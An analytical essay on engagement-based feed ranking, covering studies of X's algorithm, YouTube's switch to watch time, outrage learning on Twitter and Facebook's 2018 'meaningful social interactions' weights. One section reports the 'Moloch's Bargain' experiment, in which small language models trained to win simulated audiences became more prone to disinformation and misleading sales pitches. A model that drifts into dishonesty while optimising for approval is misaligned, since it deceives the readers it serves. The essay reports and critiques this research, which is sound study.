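*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examined whether X's algorithm promoted posts that expressed users' values. Participants reported what mattered to them in life rather than rating individual posts. The study recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party so that the sample resembled the country.

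The survey covered 19 values from psychologist Shalom Schwartz's widely used theory, including caring, tradition, hedonism and the protection of nature. A language model trained on human judgements labelled the values in each post. The researchers then took all the posts from accounts that a person followed, and no others, and estimated which values made a post more likely to appear in that person's "For You" feed.

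The algorithm was most likely to promote posts about following rules, keeping society safe and upholding tradition. It tended to demote posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature.

Epstein and colleagues compared how each person ranked the 19 values in the survey with the order in which the algorithm promoted them. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 that one was the reverse of the other. Users' values had an average correlation of 0.30 with the posts of the accounts they followed, so people generally followed accounts that shared their values. The correlation with what the algorithm promoted was −0.15. This correlation is weak, but it means that X started with posts that suited its users and, on average, made a selection that leaned slightly against their values.

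To find out why, the researchers recorded what people liked, reposted and replied to during the day after they installed the extension.

| Correlation with users' own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts the algorithm promoted, replication study | −0.20 | 0.04 |

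People mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but the posts they replied to showed no such match. Epstein and colleagues connect this with the confrontation effect, in which people engage with posts because they disagree with them. The university's own account, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), is partly wrong to report that users engage more with content they disagree with, because only 6.8% of the reactions were replies, and likes and reposts showed the opposite pattern.

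Replies are the least common reaction, but they can still have a large influence on a feed because of their high weight. If 6.8% of a user's reactions are replies and the rest are likes, replies supply about two-thirds of the total points with Twitter's 2023 weights, and about 42% with the August 2026 weights. These shares are only a rough guide because X had not published the weights it was using in autumn 2024.

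The researchers suggest a loop in which a user replies angrily to a post, the model learns that similar posts get replies from this user, and X shows more of them. Fast Company Middle East's *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, a popular account of the research in the team's own words, calls the reply weight "the smoking gun". The paper more cautiously describes the loop as consistent with the data and says that researchers still need to test it causally, in a larger sample. That caution seems right, because the study was observational and did not test the effect of changing the reply weight. The data on reactions are also thin, with 961 reactions from 149 people, of which only about 65 (6.8%) were replies.

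Replies are probably not the whole explanation either. Democrats' replies were only slightly at odds with their values, and their likes and reposts clearly matched those values, so even a mixture dominated by replies seems unlikely to produce a correlation of −0.23. Viewing time might account for some of the rest, since people may linger on posts they would never like or repost, but the researchers did not compare viewing time with users' values. Other people's reactions probably matter too, because posts that were popular across X matched participants' values less well than the posts they had personally liked or reposted.

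### The difference between the parties

The gap between Democrats and Republicans appeared in both the main study and the replication, so it is probably not due to chance. Its cause is less clear, but members of the two parties followed accounts that matched their values equally well, which rules out the explanation that Democrats had chosen to follow people they disagreed with.

Epstein and colleagues suggest that Democrats more often reply to posts that clash with their values, so what the model learns from them is more often wrong. They also found that the most popular posts on X mostly expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so a Republican who replies to a popular post is more likely than a Democrat to be agreeing with it. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein said the cause could be the supply of right-wing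 content or a psychological difference between the parties, but declined to speculate further.

A simpler possibility is that X promoted the same values equally to everyone, without a personal loop. The algorithm mainly promoted posts about tradition, rules and security, which American conservatives tend to rank higher than liberals do, so equal promotion would suit Republicans better even if no Democrat had ever written an angry reply. An experiment that randomly varied the reply weight across users could separate this explanation from the others.

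None of this shows that anyone at X set out to annoy Democrats. Expressing the difference as a ratio is also unwise, though the team's popular account does so when it calls the amplified content more than four times as misaligned for Democrats as for Republicans. The Republican figure is so close to zero that small changes in it change the ratio greatly, and in the replication it was slightly positive, so no meaningful ratio could be calculated.

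### X's answer

Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, responded to the study in August 2026 and largely accepted its diagnosis. In a post that 404 Media quoted, Bier wrote that the reply predictor had been the "largest contributor" to ragebait, meaning posts that provoke people into replying angrily. X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. According to Bier, X made the reply predictor count 15 times as much for posts by a user's friends in July, and this cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. *X's Algorithm Will Finally Prioritize Replies From People You Already Follow* (Moon, 2026) reported a related change that month, a boost for people's replies in their friends' comment sections. This may not be the change Bier meant.

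Making replies count for more on friends' posts could reduce ragebait, as the example of the photograph and the provocation shows. If the boost multiplies the reply term, the score of a friend's photograph would rise from 0.058 to about 0.41, well above the 0.127 of a stranger's provocation. But a friend's provocation would score about 2.2. The fix therefore depends on friends provoking each other less than strangers do, which is plausible but not guaranteed.

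Bier's statement is good evidence about the cause, since a company has little reason to invent a fault in its own product. It is weaker evidence that X has fixed the fault, because X is reporting on its own work and Bier did not say how the company had defined or measured ragebait. The study's data come from 2024, so they neither support nor contradict the claimed improvement. Repeating the study on today's feed would test it.

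### Can people be trusted to say what they want?

Economists have traditionally trusted what people do over what they say. Stating a preference commits people to nothing, their answers often fail to predict their behaviour, and they may tell a researcher whatever makes them look good. Someone who claims to want long articles about housing policy but always watches videos of dogs may simply prefer the videos. On this view, the gap in these studies is between what people want and what they say they want in order to look good.

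The objection has some force against the study of values on X. The algorithm demoted caring and dependability, which people in most countries say are among the things that matter most to them. If participants exaggerated how much they care about these values, the true misalignment is smaller than the measured one.

But flattery does not explain the results very well. In the Twitter study, people rejected tweets from the other side but kept tweets attacking it, which they would hardly have done to look open-minded. On X, people's stated values matched some of their behaviour, namely the accounts they followed and the posts they liked and reposted. They had little reason to like posts for show, since X had hidden likes from the general public in June 2024. The conflict is therefore partly between different kinds of behaviour, and an economist who trusts only actions still has to decide whether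 following an account or arguing with a stranger is better evidence of what a person wants.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 Americans aged 19 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with unreliable sources. To reduce the incentive to show off, they asked participants to put together a news feed for an imaginary person instead of describing their own ideal feed. The resulting feeds drew on more reliable sources than an engagement-maximising feed, and participants considered them more satisfying, though they also included entertainment and posts that suited the person. This doesn't settle participants' own preferences, because people may choose better news for someone else than they would for themselves. Kim and colleagues also excluded volunteers who showed no gap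 between what they said they wanted and what they engaged with, so the study cannot show how common the gap is.

Another test is whether people can recognise and use a feed built on their answers. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025) let users set how much weight each value should have in their feed. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, users created feeds that reflected their chosen values and differed substantially from their existing engagement-based feeds. Stated preferences are therefore more than noise. The experiments did not test whether people would still want such a feed after six months.

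Acting on people's answers, even sincere ones, may seem paternalistic when their behaviour points elsewhere. Kleinberg and colleagues openly assume that the reflective self's preferences are the person's real ones, and one could reject that assumption. A tired person might need an evening of silly videos, whatever they tell a survey about self-improvement. The model can allow for this, though, because the reflective self may value silly videos highly. The loss in the model is the time spent watching after that self has had enough.

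The charge of paternalism is strongest when a company decides what is good for people without asking them, and much weaker when users set the goal themselves. Nobody considers an alarm clock paternalistic for waking them at the time they chose. Engagement-based ranking isn't neutral either, since someone at the company has to choose the weights. *The Missing Link* points out that current platforms give users no way to ask for qualities they cannot see, such as whether someone has checked the facts in an article from an unfamiliar source. Following an account is one of the few deliberate choices users can still make, and it matters less than it used to. According to *The Missing Link*, posts from friends and followed accounts now make up only 7% of what people see on Instagram and 17% on Facebook.

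The conflict is harder to resolve when people sincerely want something that may be bad for everyone else. Epstein told 404 Media that feeds based on values could turn into "value echo chambers", which he called scary. Showing people opponents they have asked not to see would override their considered wishes as well as their impulses, and would have to be justified by the interests of society.

Sometimes it may be possible to avoid that choice. Milli and colleagues tested a version of their simulated feed that changed only how ties were broken. When a person had rated several tweets equally, it favoured those without hostility towards the other side instead of choosing at random. This version never put a tweet above one the person had said they wanted more, yet it contained far less hostility than Twitter's ranking and did not give people more content from their own side.

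## How creators change what they make

The studies of Twitter and X compared ways of choosing from posts that people had already written. But creators notice which posts do well and may change what they write next to suit what the ranking rewards. This is called a supply-side response. It can undo the benefits of a ranking that looks good in a short test, because the test used posts that creators wrote for the old ranking.

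### A contest between quality and clickbait

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) treat ranking as a contest in *Clickbait vs. Quality*. Each creator makes one post and decides how much quality to put into it and how much to rely on gaming tricks, such as a sensational headline or an insult. Both raise engagement, but users benefit from quality and dislike the tricks. The tricks also take less effort. A writer can make a tweet more offensive by changing a few words, while checking its facts might take an afternoon.

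In a simple version of the model, with q for quality and g for gaming:

engagement = q + g

cost to the creator = q + γg

benefit to the user = q − g/t + α

A unit of quality costs 1 and a unit of gaming costs γ, where 0 ≤ γ < 1. The user's tolerance for tricks is t, and α is the benefit the user would get from a post made with no effort. All creators post at the same time. The platform rules out any post whose benefit to the user is negative, since the user would ignore it, and shows the remaining post with the highest engagement. The winner earns 1 and the others earn nothing, but all creators bear their costs whether or not they win.

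Gaming increases engagement with less effort than quality does, so creators use it first. They improve quality only when they need to keep users from leaving. Quality and gaming therefore rise together. Immorlica and colleagues prove that if all users are alike and gaming takes some effort, a post with more gaming than another has at least as much quality. By this reasoning, we should expect clickbait headlines on good articles too.

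No creator can settle on one fixed post, because a rival who knew about it could make a slightly more engaging one. So in equilibrium, where no one can gain by changing only their own plan, creators vary their effort at random.

Suppose there are two creators and t and α are both 1. If gaming is free, each creator picks a quality between 0 and 1, with every level equally likely, and sets gaming one unit higher than quality. A creator who picks 0.6 pays 0.6 and wins 60% of the time, so the expected profit is zero, as it is at every other quality level. The higher of the two qualities averages two-thirds, so the user sees average quality of 0.67 and average gaming of 1.67, for a benefit of 0.67 − 1.67 + 1 = 0.

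Now suppose a unit of gaming costs 0.5. Winning is still worth only 1, so no creator will spend more than that, and part of that spending now goes to gaming. The most elaborate post has a quality of one-third, and half of the time a creator invests nothing in quality. The average quality the user sees falls to 0.14. The table applies the paper's formulas to a few more cases.

| Ranking | Cost of gaming (γ) | Average quality seen | Average gaming seen | Benefit to the user |
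|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement | 0 | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement | 0.1 | 0.52 | 1.51 | 0.003 |
| By engagement | 0.5 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By engagement | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Random | any | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| By quality | any | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |

Immorlica and colleagues conclude that platforms might raise the quality people consume by publishing their ranking formulas, since creators would then waste less effort working out how to game them. The last column of the table suggests that this may not help users. When gaming takes more effort in this example, quality falls but users end up better off because they see fewer tricks. When gaming takes no effort, creators do enough of it to cancel everything users gain from quality.

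Effort cannot improve a creator's chances of being recommended when recommendations are random, so both creators post something effortless and the user gets α, which is 1 here. With identical users, Immorlica and colleagues prove that random recommendations always beat engagement-based ranking if α is positive. If α is zero or negative, users get nothing from either method. With two kinds of users who differ in tolerance, either method can do better. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether effortless posts have any value to users, as a friend's holiday photograph probably does and an effortless lecture on tax law probably doesn't.

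Ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality. If there are many groups of users with very different tolerances, a creator can realistically aim at only one of them, so the expected reward shrinks and creators invest less. The paper's example has two creators and assumes that gaming takes no effort. The result cannot occur when all users are alike, and a real platform would also need a way to measure quality.

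The researchers tested whether quality and gaming rise together in practice, using tweets from Milli and colleagues' survey of Twitter users. They measured gaming by readers' ratings of the tweet author's anger, and quality by the number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-based feeds and 0.09 in the chronological ones. For political tweets alone, the correlations were 0.09 and 0.14 respectively, and for other tweets they were 0.05 and almost zero.

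These correlations are weak, and the test is not very demanding. Likes are a form of engagement, so an angry tweet may get more of them because it is angry rather than because its author took more care. Many other emotions, including positive ones, also correlated with more likes. The data fit the model, but they would look much the same if people just liked emotional tweets.

### YouTube moves from clicks to watch time

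In late 2011, YouTube gave prominent places to videos posted in response to popular ones. Uploaders who became known as the "Reply Girls" posted about five such responses a day, with sexualised thumbnails. *Is the YouTube animation algorithm friendly?* (Ribes, 2020) reports that many viewers disliked the videos, complained in the comments or left before the end, but the system counted both the visits and the complaints in the videos' favour. YouTube labelled the Reply Girls' videos as spam in February 2012, and in the same year it changed the target its system optimised for.

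On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the main factor in its recommendations. Cristos Goodrow, then YouTube's director of engineering for search and discovery, told Business Insider in an interview reposted by VideoNuze that views fell by about 20% in a day. Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported that YouTube extended the change to search in October.

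Some creators lost their living. Goodrow recalled a caller who had quit a job to make videos that Goodrow considered misleading, and who could no longer pay the mortgage. Within months, others were changing their videos to suit a target they had partly misunderstood. In a post explaining the change, YouTube wrote that some creators had shortened their videos, hoping that a larger share of viewers would finish them, while others had made them longer to collect more minutes. It told both groups that they were mistaken, because the system favoured videos that led to longer visits to the site as a whole.

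The switch also hurt animators, who had not misled viewers. A short cartoon can take weeks to draw but only a few minutes to watch. Ribes examined 3,376 videos that 25 animation channels posted between 2006 and 2018. The average number of videos per channel rose from about 9 in 2011 (28 videos from three channels) to about 33 in 2012 (229 videos from seven channels), and it stayed above 30 afterwards. According to Ribes, the channels made more and longer videos but less animation, with simpler drawing, animated vlogs and films made with video-game engines. One channel in the sample posted two or three Minecraft films a day, while another released a 3D animation about every three months.

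This is suggestive, but three channels are a poor baseline. Ribes also took the sample from a 2019 list of leading animation channels, so animators who gave up after 2012 are probably missing. YouTube changed its payment rules during the same period, so it is hard to attribute the trend to the ranking alone.

The evidence that creators padded their videos has the same problem. Digiday's *Creators are making longer videos to cater to the YouTube algorithm* describes a creator whose videos went from six or seven minutes to between 12 and 16. But he made this change after YouTube removed the ads from some of his videos, and a longer video has room for several ad breaks, so he would have had a reason to make longer videos even if the ranking had ignored watch time.

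Figures on viewers are a little more reliable. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks* reported that people watched an average of 3.95 minutes per video after the switch, up from 3.39 in January 2012 and 2.96 in March 2011. (Business Insider gives the earlier figure as one minute, possibly confusing it with the one-minute increase.) YouTube said total viewing rose immediately, but Softpedia reported that it fell. The average could have risen even if no creator had changed anything, because YouTube had started to recommend videos that people watched for longer.

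Optimising for watch time made misleading thumbnails less profitable, which is its best-documented effect. It also gave creators a reason to look for other tricks.

### Marketers read X's weights

Publishers and political parties also adapted when Facebook changed its ranking in 2018, but they could not look up the weights. On X they can. Fifteen days after X published its weights in August 2026, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, offered musicians a new "playbook" on the music-industry site Hypebot. It told them to:

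- end promotional posts with a question, such as which mix of a song to release first;
- get their keenest fans to comment within 15 minutes;
- upload clips of 30 to 60 seconds directly to X;
- put links to Spotify or ticket sites in the first reply instead of the post itself.

Some of this follows from the code. A reply had ten times the weight of a like, and viewing time had its own weight. But Houghton also wrote that X automatically penalises posts with outside links, and that comments in the first 30 minutes decide whether a post spreads. The published score gives little support for either rule. It adds up predictions of what readers will do and doesn't directly count whether a post contains a link. The model could still predict fewer likes for a post with a link if people who leave for Spotify rarely come back to like it, but that would be a learned pattern rather than a penalty X imposes.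 The best-known time limit in the code removes most posts after 48 hours, not 30 minutes. Houghton's list also leaves out copying a post's link, which has the largest weight of any common action.

The advice to ask questions may already have backfired. If a musician asks fans to vote on a mix, X could now label the post as one that pushes people to reply, and the post could lose the points the question was meant to earn.

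Most of these tips are the low-effort tricks described in the contest model. Moving a link or adding a question takes seconds, while recording a good clip takes work. This gives some reason to doubt that published weights will improve what people post. However, Houghton's article shows only what a marketer recommended, not what musicians did. A rule also doesn't have to be in the code to change what people make, since musicians will move their links if they believe there is a link penalty.

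### Learning from likes

Most people who post have never read a marketing guide, but they may learn what works from the likes and shares they get. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) found this on Twitter in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained software on 26,000 labelled tweets to recognise moral outrage, which they defined as feelings such as anger or disgust at a perceived wrong, together with blame or a wish to punish. They applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. About half had tweeted about Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, and the rest about a passenger's forcible removal from a United Airlines plane.

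When people received more likes and shares than before for expressing outrage, they expressed slightly more of it the next day. If the likes and shares doubled, say from five per tweet to ten, outrage rose by 2–3%. This estimate controls for how often people tweeted, their number of followers, how much outrage they had expressed in the past week, and the feedback on their other tweets.

Brady and colleagues argue that such small effects can add up over time and across a network, and that politicians with large followings may see feedback rise by much more than 100%. This is plausible, but the study did not measure how much they add up to. The effects were also weaker among people who had been tweeting for longer, so it would be wrong to compound 3% a day for years.

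The result replicated in both groups of users, but some of the details did not. In the Kavanaugh group, people expressed less outrage after receiving less feedback than usual, but the United group showed no reliable effect of this kind. Feedback on negative tweets in general had a small effect in the Kavanaugh group and none in the United group, so people seem to have been learning something more specific than negativity.

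People also seemed to copy those around them. Users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage, even after controlling for their own ideology. Likes influenced these users less, perhaps because they already knew from their feeds what their followers expected. The data cannot rule out the possibility that angry people choose extreme networks.

Two experiments, each with 120 participants, tested cause and effect more directly. In the first, participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a simulated network. One group saw nine tweets that expressed outrage, while the other saw only neutral tweets. Participants then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, trying to collect as many likes as possible. Outraged tweets earned more likes on average.

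On the first choice, people who had seen the outraged feed favoured the outraged tweet by odds of about five to one, while those who had seen the neutral feed favoured the neutral tweet by 1.7 to one. Both groups then chose outrage more often as they received likes. The odds of choosing it rose by about 10% per round in the neutral group and 4% in the outrage group, which had less left to learn.

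In the second experiment, participants received more likes for tweets that matched the kind of feed they had seen. Those in the neutral group now learned to post neutral tweets, and they responded to likes more strongly than the outrage group did. This suggests that people can learn restraint as well as outrage from likes, which is encouraging for anyone who wants to redesign a feed.

The experiments show that people can learn from likes when a researcher asks them to collect likes. They do not show how much people care about likes when posting as themselves, or whether people who express more outrage also feel more of it. Brady and colleagues reasonably argue that ranking affects what people learn because it determines how many others see a post and can like it. But people would learn something from likes in a chronological feed too, and none of the four studies varied the ranking, so they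 do not show how much engagement-based ranking adds.

### Selection without persuasion

Supply can also change when nobody learns anything. Imagine a site with 100 calm creators and 100 provocative ones, none of whom ever changes style. The ranking gives the provocative ones more readers, so only 2% of them give up each month, compared with 5% of the calm ones. After two years about 62 provocative and 29 calm creators remain, and the provocative share has risen from 50% to 68%. (All of these numbers are invented.)

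Clementson makes a similar point in calling engagement-based ranking a "selection environment", though in his account creators also learn which messages spread. A gradual change in supply would explain how experiments can find little or no effect on readers' beliefs over a few months while the information available to those readers gets worse. Even a reader who distrusts every sensational story has fewer careful ones to choose from if the writers who produced careful stories have left.

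The political scientist Kevin Munger suggests that the audience's feedback to producers is "by far the largest effect" of social media. That is a strong claim given the present evidence. Brady and colleagues found a small effect per day, and the YouTube case shows that some creators adapted or left, but it doesn't show how the overall supply of content changed.

The selection argument also needs predictions of its own, because null results about readers can't count against it if they are all compatible with harm to the supply of content. It predicts, for example, that when a platform raises the reward for replies, creators who attract many replies will post more and stay longer than similar creators who don't. Researchers could test this with records of who joins, who leaves and what each account posts. The records would have to include accounts that have since disappeared, which a list of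 today's successful channels leaves out.

### Language models that compete for an audience

Researchers can run this whole process in a laboratory by training a language model on whichever of its posts win and then measuring how its writing has changed. El and Zou did this in *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. They instructed the models to stay truthful and had them write sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about news articles.

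A model wrote two texts about each product, candidate or article. GPT-4o-mini played twenty readers with different life stories, who each commented on both texts and picked one. El and Zou then trained the model on the text that most readers preferred. In a second method, called text feedback, they also trained it to predict the readers' comments. GPT-4o then checked what the models wrote about 1,024 new items per task.

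On social media, Qwen trained with text feedback won 57.5% of contests against its untrained version. The share of its posts that contained disinformation rose from 1.7% to 4.8%, or from about 17 posts in 1,024 to about 49. Some of the errors were small. One post, for example, changed the source article's death toll from "at least 78" to 80.

The table shows how often GPT-4o flagged each behaviour before and after training with text feedback. The last two columns show the relative changes averaged over both models and both training methods. For the second audience, El and Zou described readers by age, sex, education, income and place of residence instead of by life stories.

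| Behaviour | Qwen | Llama | Average change, first audience | Average change, second audience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9% → 1.3% | 2.3% → 2.6% | +29% | +18% |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7% → 7.2% | 5.1% → 6.4% | +25% | 0% |
| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7% → 29.9% | 23.0% → 25.0% | +10% | +19% |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7% → 4.8% | 7.8% → 5.5% | +71% | +9% |
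| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6% → 1.9% | 1.0% → 1.4% | +22% | −6% |

With the first audience, most kinds of bad behaviour became more common as the models got better at winning, even though nobody rewarded lying as such. A language model can invent a detail as easily as it can state a true one, which resembles the case in the contest model where gaming takes no effort.

But Llama's social media posts became more accurate even as they won more often. The two models started with very different rates of disinformation but ended with similar ones, 4.8% and 5.5%. Perhaps the simulated readers liked a particular style, and training moved both models towards it from opposite directions. The paper's abstract partly obscures the difference between the models by pairing Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% increase in disinformation.

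The results with the second audience are a bigger problem for the claim that competition makes models less truthful. The models also got better at winning over this audience, and populism and misleading sales pitches still increased. But disinformation in campaign statements did not rise on average, and disinformation on social media rose much less than with the first audience. El and Zou acknowledge that the strength of the effect depends on the audience. Populism is also an odd thing to count as misalignment, since a candidate can attack elites without saying anything false.

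El and Zou tested one result on people. In 925 comparisons, participants preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's 56.2% of the time, almost the same rate as the simulated readers. This is good evidence that simulated shoppers can stand in for real ones in judging which description sounds more appealing. It doesn't carry over easily to politics or news, where El and Zou ran no such test. Their simulated readers compared two messages once, without seeing the source, whereas real followers may already know the facts, or learn them later and stop trusting the account. El and Zou therefore propose training models on feedback from real people, who could recognise a made-up detail and penalise it.

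## Facebook's 2018 switch to "meaningful social interactions"

On 11 January 2018 Facebook announced that its main feed, then called the News Feed, would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", or MSI, between friends, family and members of the same groups. This is the best-documented case of a platform changing what its feed rewards, because Frances Haugen, a former product manager at the company, disclosed more than 1,300 internal documents to American regulators and Congress in 2021. The *Wall Street Journal* published the first reports that September, and a group of 17 news organisations followed in October. Gizmodo has been releasing the documents themselves since 2022, and *Read the Facebook Papers for Yourself*, by Cameron, Wodinsky and colleagues, lists them by subject. Many are notes in which individual employees, often from teams responsible for limiting harm,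 argue a case to colleagues. They are good evidence of what those employees found and believed, but they do not represent the company's considered view.

### The fall in comments

Comments, likes and reshares on Facebook declined during 2017, according to Hagey and Horwitz's *Journal* report, *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place*. Original posts had been declining for years. Employees feared that people might eventually stop using Facebook. They never established the cause of the declines, but suspected that video and other professional content was crowding out posts by ordinary people.

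*Here's What the Facebook Papers Say About the Ranking Algorithms* (Cameron, Wodinsky and DeGeurin, 2022) describes a May 2018 presentation, "Is Ranking Good?", by a Facebook employee. The employee argued that a good ranking algorithm removes the downside of befriending people one barely knows, because it hides their dull posts. On this view, a friend becomes somebody who might one day share something interesting, and people share less about their own lives. Colleagues disagreed in the comments. If the argument is right, Facebook was using ranking to reverse a decline in personal sharing that ranking had helped to cause.

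Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, gave a different reason for the change. He said research had found passive viewing, especially of video, to be worse for people's well-being than interacting with others, and he expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Inside the company, employees also talked about reversing the fall in engagement. In a training video, one employee cited both an "ethical duty" not to turn users into zombies and the risk that people would leave an app that was bad for them. These motives are compatible, so the commercial one doesn't prove the concern for well-being was insincere.

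### How the points worked

The feed team adopted its new goal in November 2017 and had little more than a month to decide how to weight each kind of interaction. CNN's Metz reports in *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs* that the team set the weights by surveying more than 69,000 people in five countries about the feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. Respondents cared more about who interacted with them than about how. Many placed little value on having their posts reshared, because they saw a reshare as something between the sharer and the sharer's friends.

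The team also looked at experiments in which Facebook had given some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments. It used the results to predict how many more original posts people would write after receiving each kind of feedback. The points therefore reflected both how much people valued an interaction and how much it encouraged them to post.

Facebook then multiplied the points by a number based on how close the two people were. The table takes the points for early 2018 and applies the two multipliers that Metz reports.

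| Interaction | Full points | Members of the same group (× 0.5) | Strangers (× 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Reaction emoji, or reshare without added text | 5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 | 15 | 9 |

A comment counted as significant if it contained at least five different words or symbols. Hagey and Horwitz report slightly different points for event replies but agree on the rest. The multipliers favoured friends, as Facebook had promised, but if close friends got full points, a stranger's significant comment was still worth nine times as much as a close friend's like.

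Facebook used this total to judge its success and arranged the feed to increase it. One part of the ranking, called "downstream MSI", moved a post up a user's feed if the model predicted that people further along a chain of reshares would comment on it or share it. Those people could be several steps away from the user, so a change intended to bring friends together also rewarded reactions among strangers.

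A company spokeswoman told Metz that MSI was no "sea change", since Facebook's ranking had already counted likes, comments and shares. She also said the company had tested three versions on some users before the launch. If she was right, it would be wrong to attribute everything that happened in 2018 to the new points.

### The first year

By the company's own measures, the change mostly succeeded. In tests in August 2018, it slowed the fall in comments and, for the most part, increased the number of daily users. Hagey and Horwitz write that people spent less time on the platform, as Zuckerberg had predicted. Metz, however, cites an internal note from November 2019 in which employees listed time spent looking at the feed among the measures that rose in 2018. The two accounts may refer to different periods or ways of measuring time.

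The results also varied by country. In April 2018 employees found that optimising for meaningful social interactions (MSI) was reducing daily use among Android users in India, and by the end of September Facebook was combining MSI with more video in 11 countries. Early in 2019 the ranking team concluded that optimising for MSI no longer increased the number of visits.

Users benefited in one respect, because content shared by their close connections was more trustworthy and they found it more meaningful than content from distant acquaintances. But when Facebook's data scientists repeatedly surveyed users in the summer of 2018, many said the quality of their feeds had declined.

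Publishers lost readers, as Facebook had warned. Traffic in the first half of 2018 fell by 13% at BuzzFeed, 12% at ABC News, 46% at Breitbart and 53% at Topix, a local discussion site, compared with the previous six months. Publishers therefore had a reason to complain about the change whether or not it made the feed angrier.

### What publishers and parties told Facebook

In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, complained in an email to a senior Facebook official that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform". One of BuzzFeed's most successful posts was a list called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying", which received 16,000 comments and 13,000 shares. In many of the comments, people criticised BuzzFeed for publishing it or argued with each other about race. Peretti wrote that junk science and disgusting images were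 also doing well. News videos and articles about self-care and animals were struggling. Peretti was an interested party, but he was complaining about posts that had brought his own company attention.

That November a Facebook researcher looked into it and found that links to BuzzFeed received more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the same was true of 13 other popular publishers. This is only a correlation, since an upsetting story may attract both clicks and hostile comments without the comments causing the clicks. The analysis also did not show that the pattern began in 2018. It did show that a publisher watching its traffic could easily conclude that provoking hostility would bring more clicks.

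Facebook's data scientists also found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were "inordinately prevalent among reshares". They concluded that the ranking's heavy weighting of reshares was making angry voices louder. The finding is again a correlation, since reshared posts might have been worse than others under any ranking. Even then, giving reshares more weight would probably put more of this content in people's feeds.

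The evidence about political parties comes from Facebook's interviews with parties in several European countries, which two of its researchers reported on in April 2019. A Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and explicitly attributed the shift to the algorithm. Spanish parties said they had learned to attack their opponents harshly because nothing else got as much engagement. Some parties said they had changed their policy positions to do better on Facebook. The researchers heard similar complaints from Taiwan and India.

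Parties have a motive to blame an algorithm for their own attacks, but many of the complaints came from parties that admitted to behaving badly, and some of these said they worried about the long-term effects on democracy. The researchers could have compared the parties' claims with their posts, which would have been much stronger evidence than the parties' own estimates.

Dominik Batorski, a founder of the Polish analytics firm Sotrender, compared posts on the parties' official pages from before and after the 2018 change for a *Washington Post* article that Stars and Stripes (2021) reprinted. Widely shared posts were more often negative after 2018, whereas before then both positive and negative posts had done well. Facebook therefore does seem to have begun rewarding negativity more, as the parties said. The parties' own behaviour fitted their account less well. Civic Platform, the main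 opposition party, had become more negative in 2015, after it lost power and long before MSI, while Law and Justice, the governing party, became more positive on its main page after 2018. However, much of the nastier campaigning took place outside the official pages, which were all that Batorski examined.

Constella Intelligence, a company that studies digital risks, found that insults and threats on public Facebook pages about politics in Spain rose by 43% in the 15 months after the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017. This figure is harder still to interpret because the period began before the ranking change, during a national crisis.

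### The angry reaction

In 2016 Facebook introduced five emoji reactions to posts: "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" and "angry". From 2017 it counted each as five likes. Employees reasoned that people who chose an emoji had probably been moved more than people who pressed "like". According to Nieman Lab (2021), an employee asked early on whether the extra weight would fill the feed with controversial posts instead of agreeable ones.

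The *Washington Post*'s Merrill and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’*, traced what happened to the weights.

| Date | "Angry", in likes | "Love" and "sad", in likes |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 5 |
| 2018 | 4 | 4 |
| 2020, before September | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 2 |

In 2019 Facebook's data scientists found that angry reactions were much more common on misinformation, toxic posts, low-quality political news and anti-vaccine posts. From July, employees proposed reducing the value of several emoji reactions to that of a like or to zero. Facebook was about to adopt a version of this worldwide but dropped it because some people at the company did not want to treat one emotion differently from another. One employee raised the reasonable concern that protest movements against corrupt governments might depend on posts that make people angry.

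Further research showed that people consistently disliked getting angry reactions on their own posts, whether from friends or strangers. This gave Facebook a reason to reduce the weight without deciding which political anger was justified. According to Metz, the team also consulted the communications department in July 2020 about whether a weight of 0 or 0.5 would be easier to defend in public.

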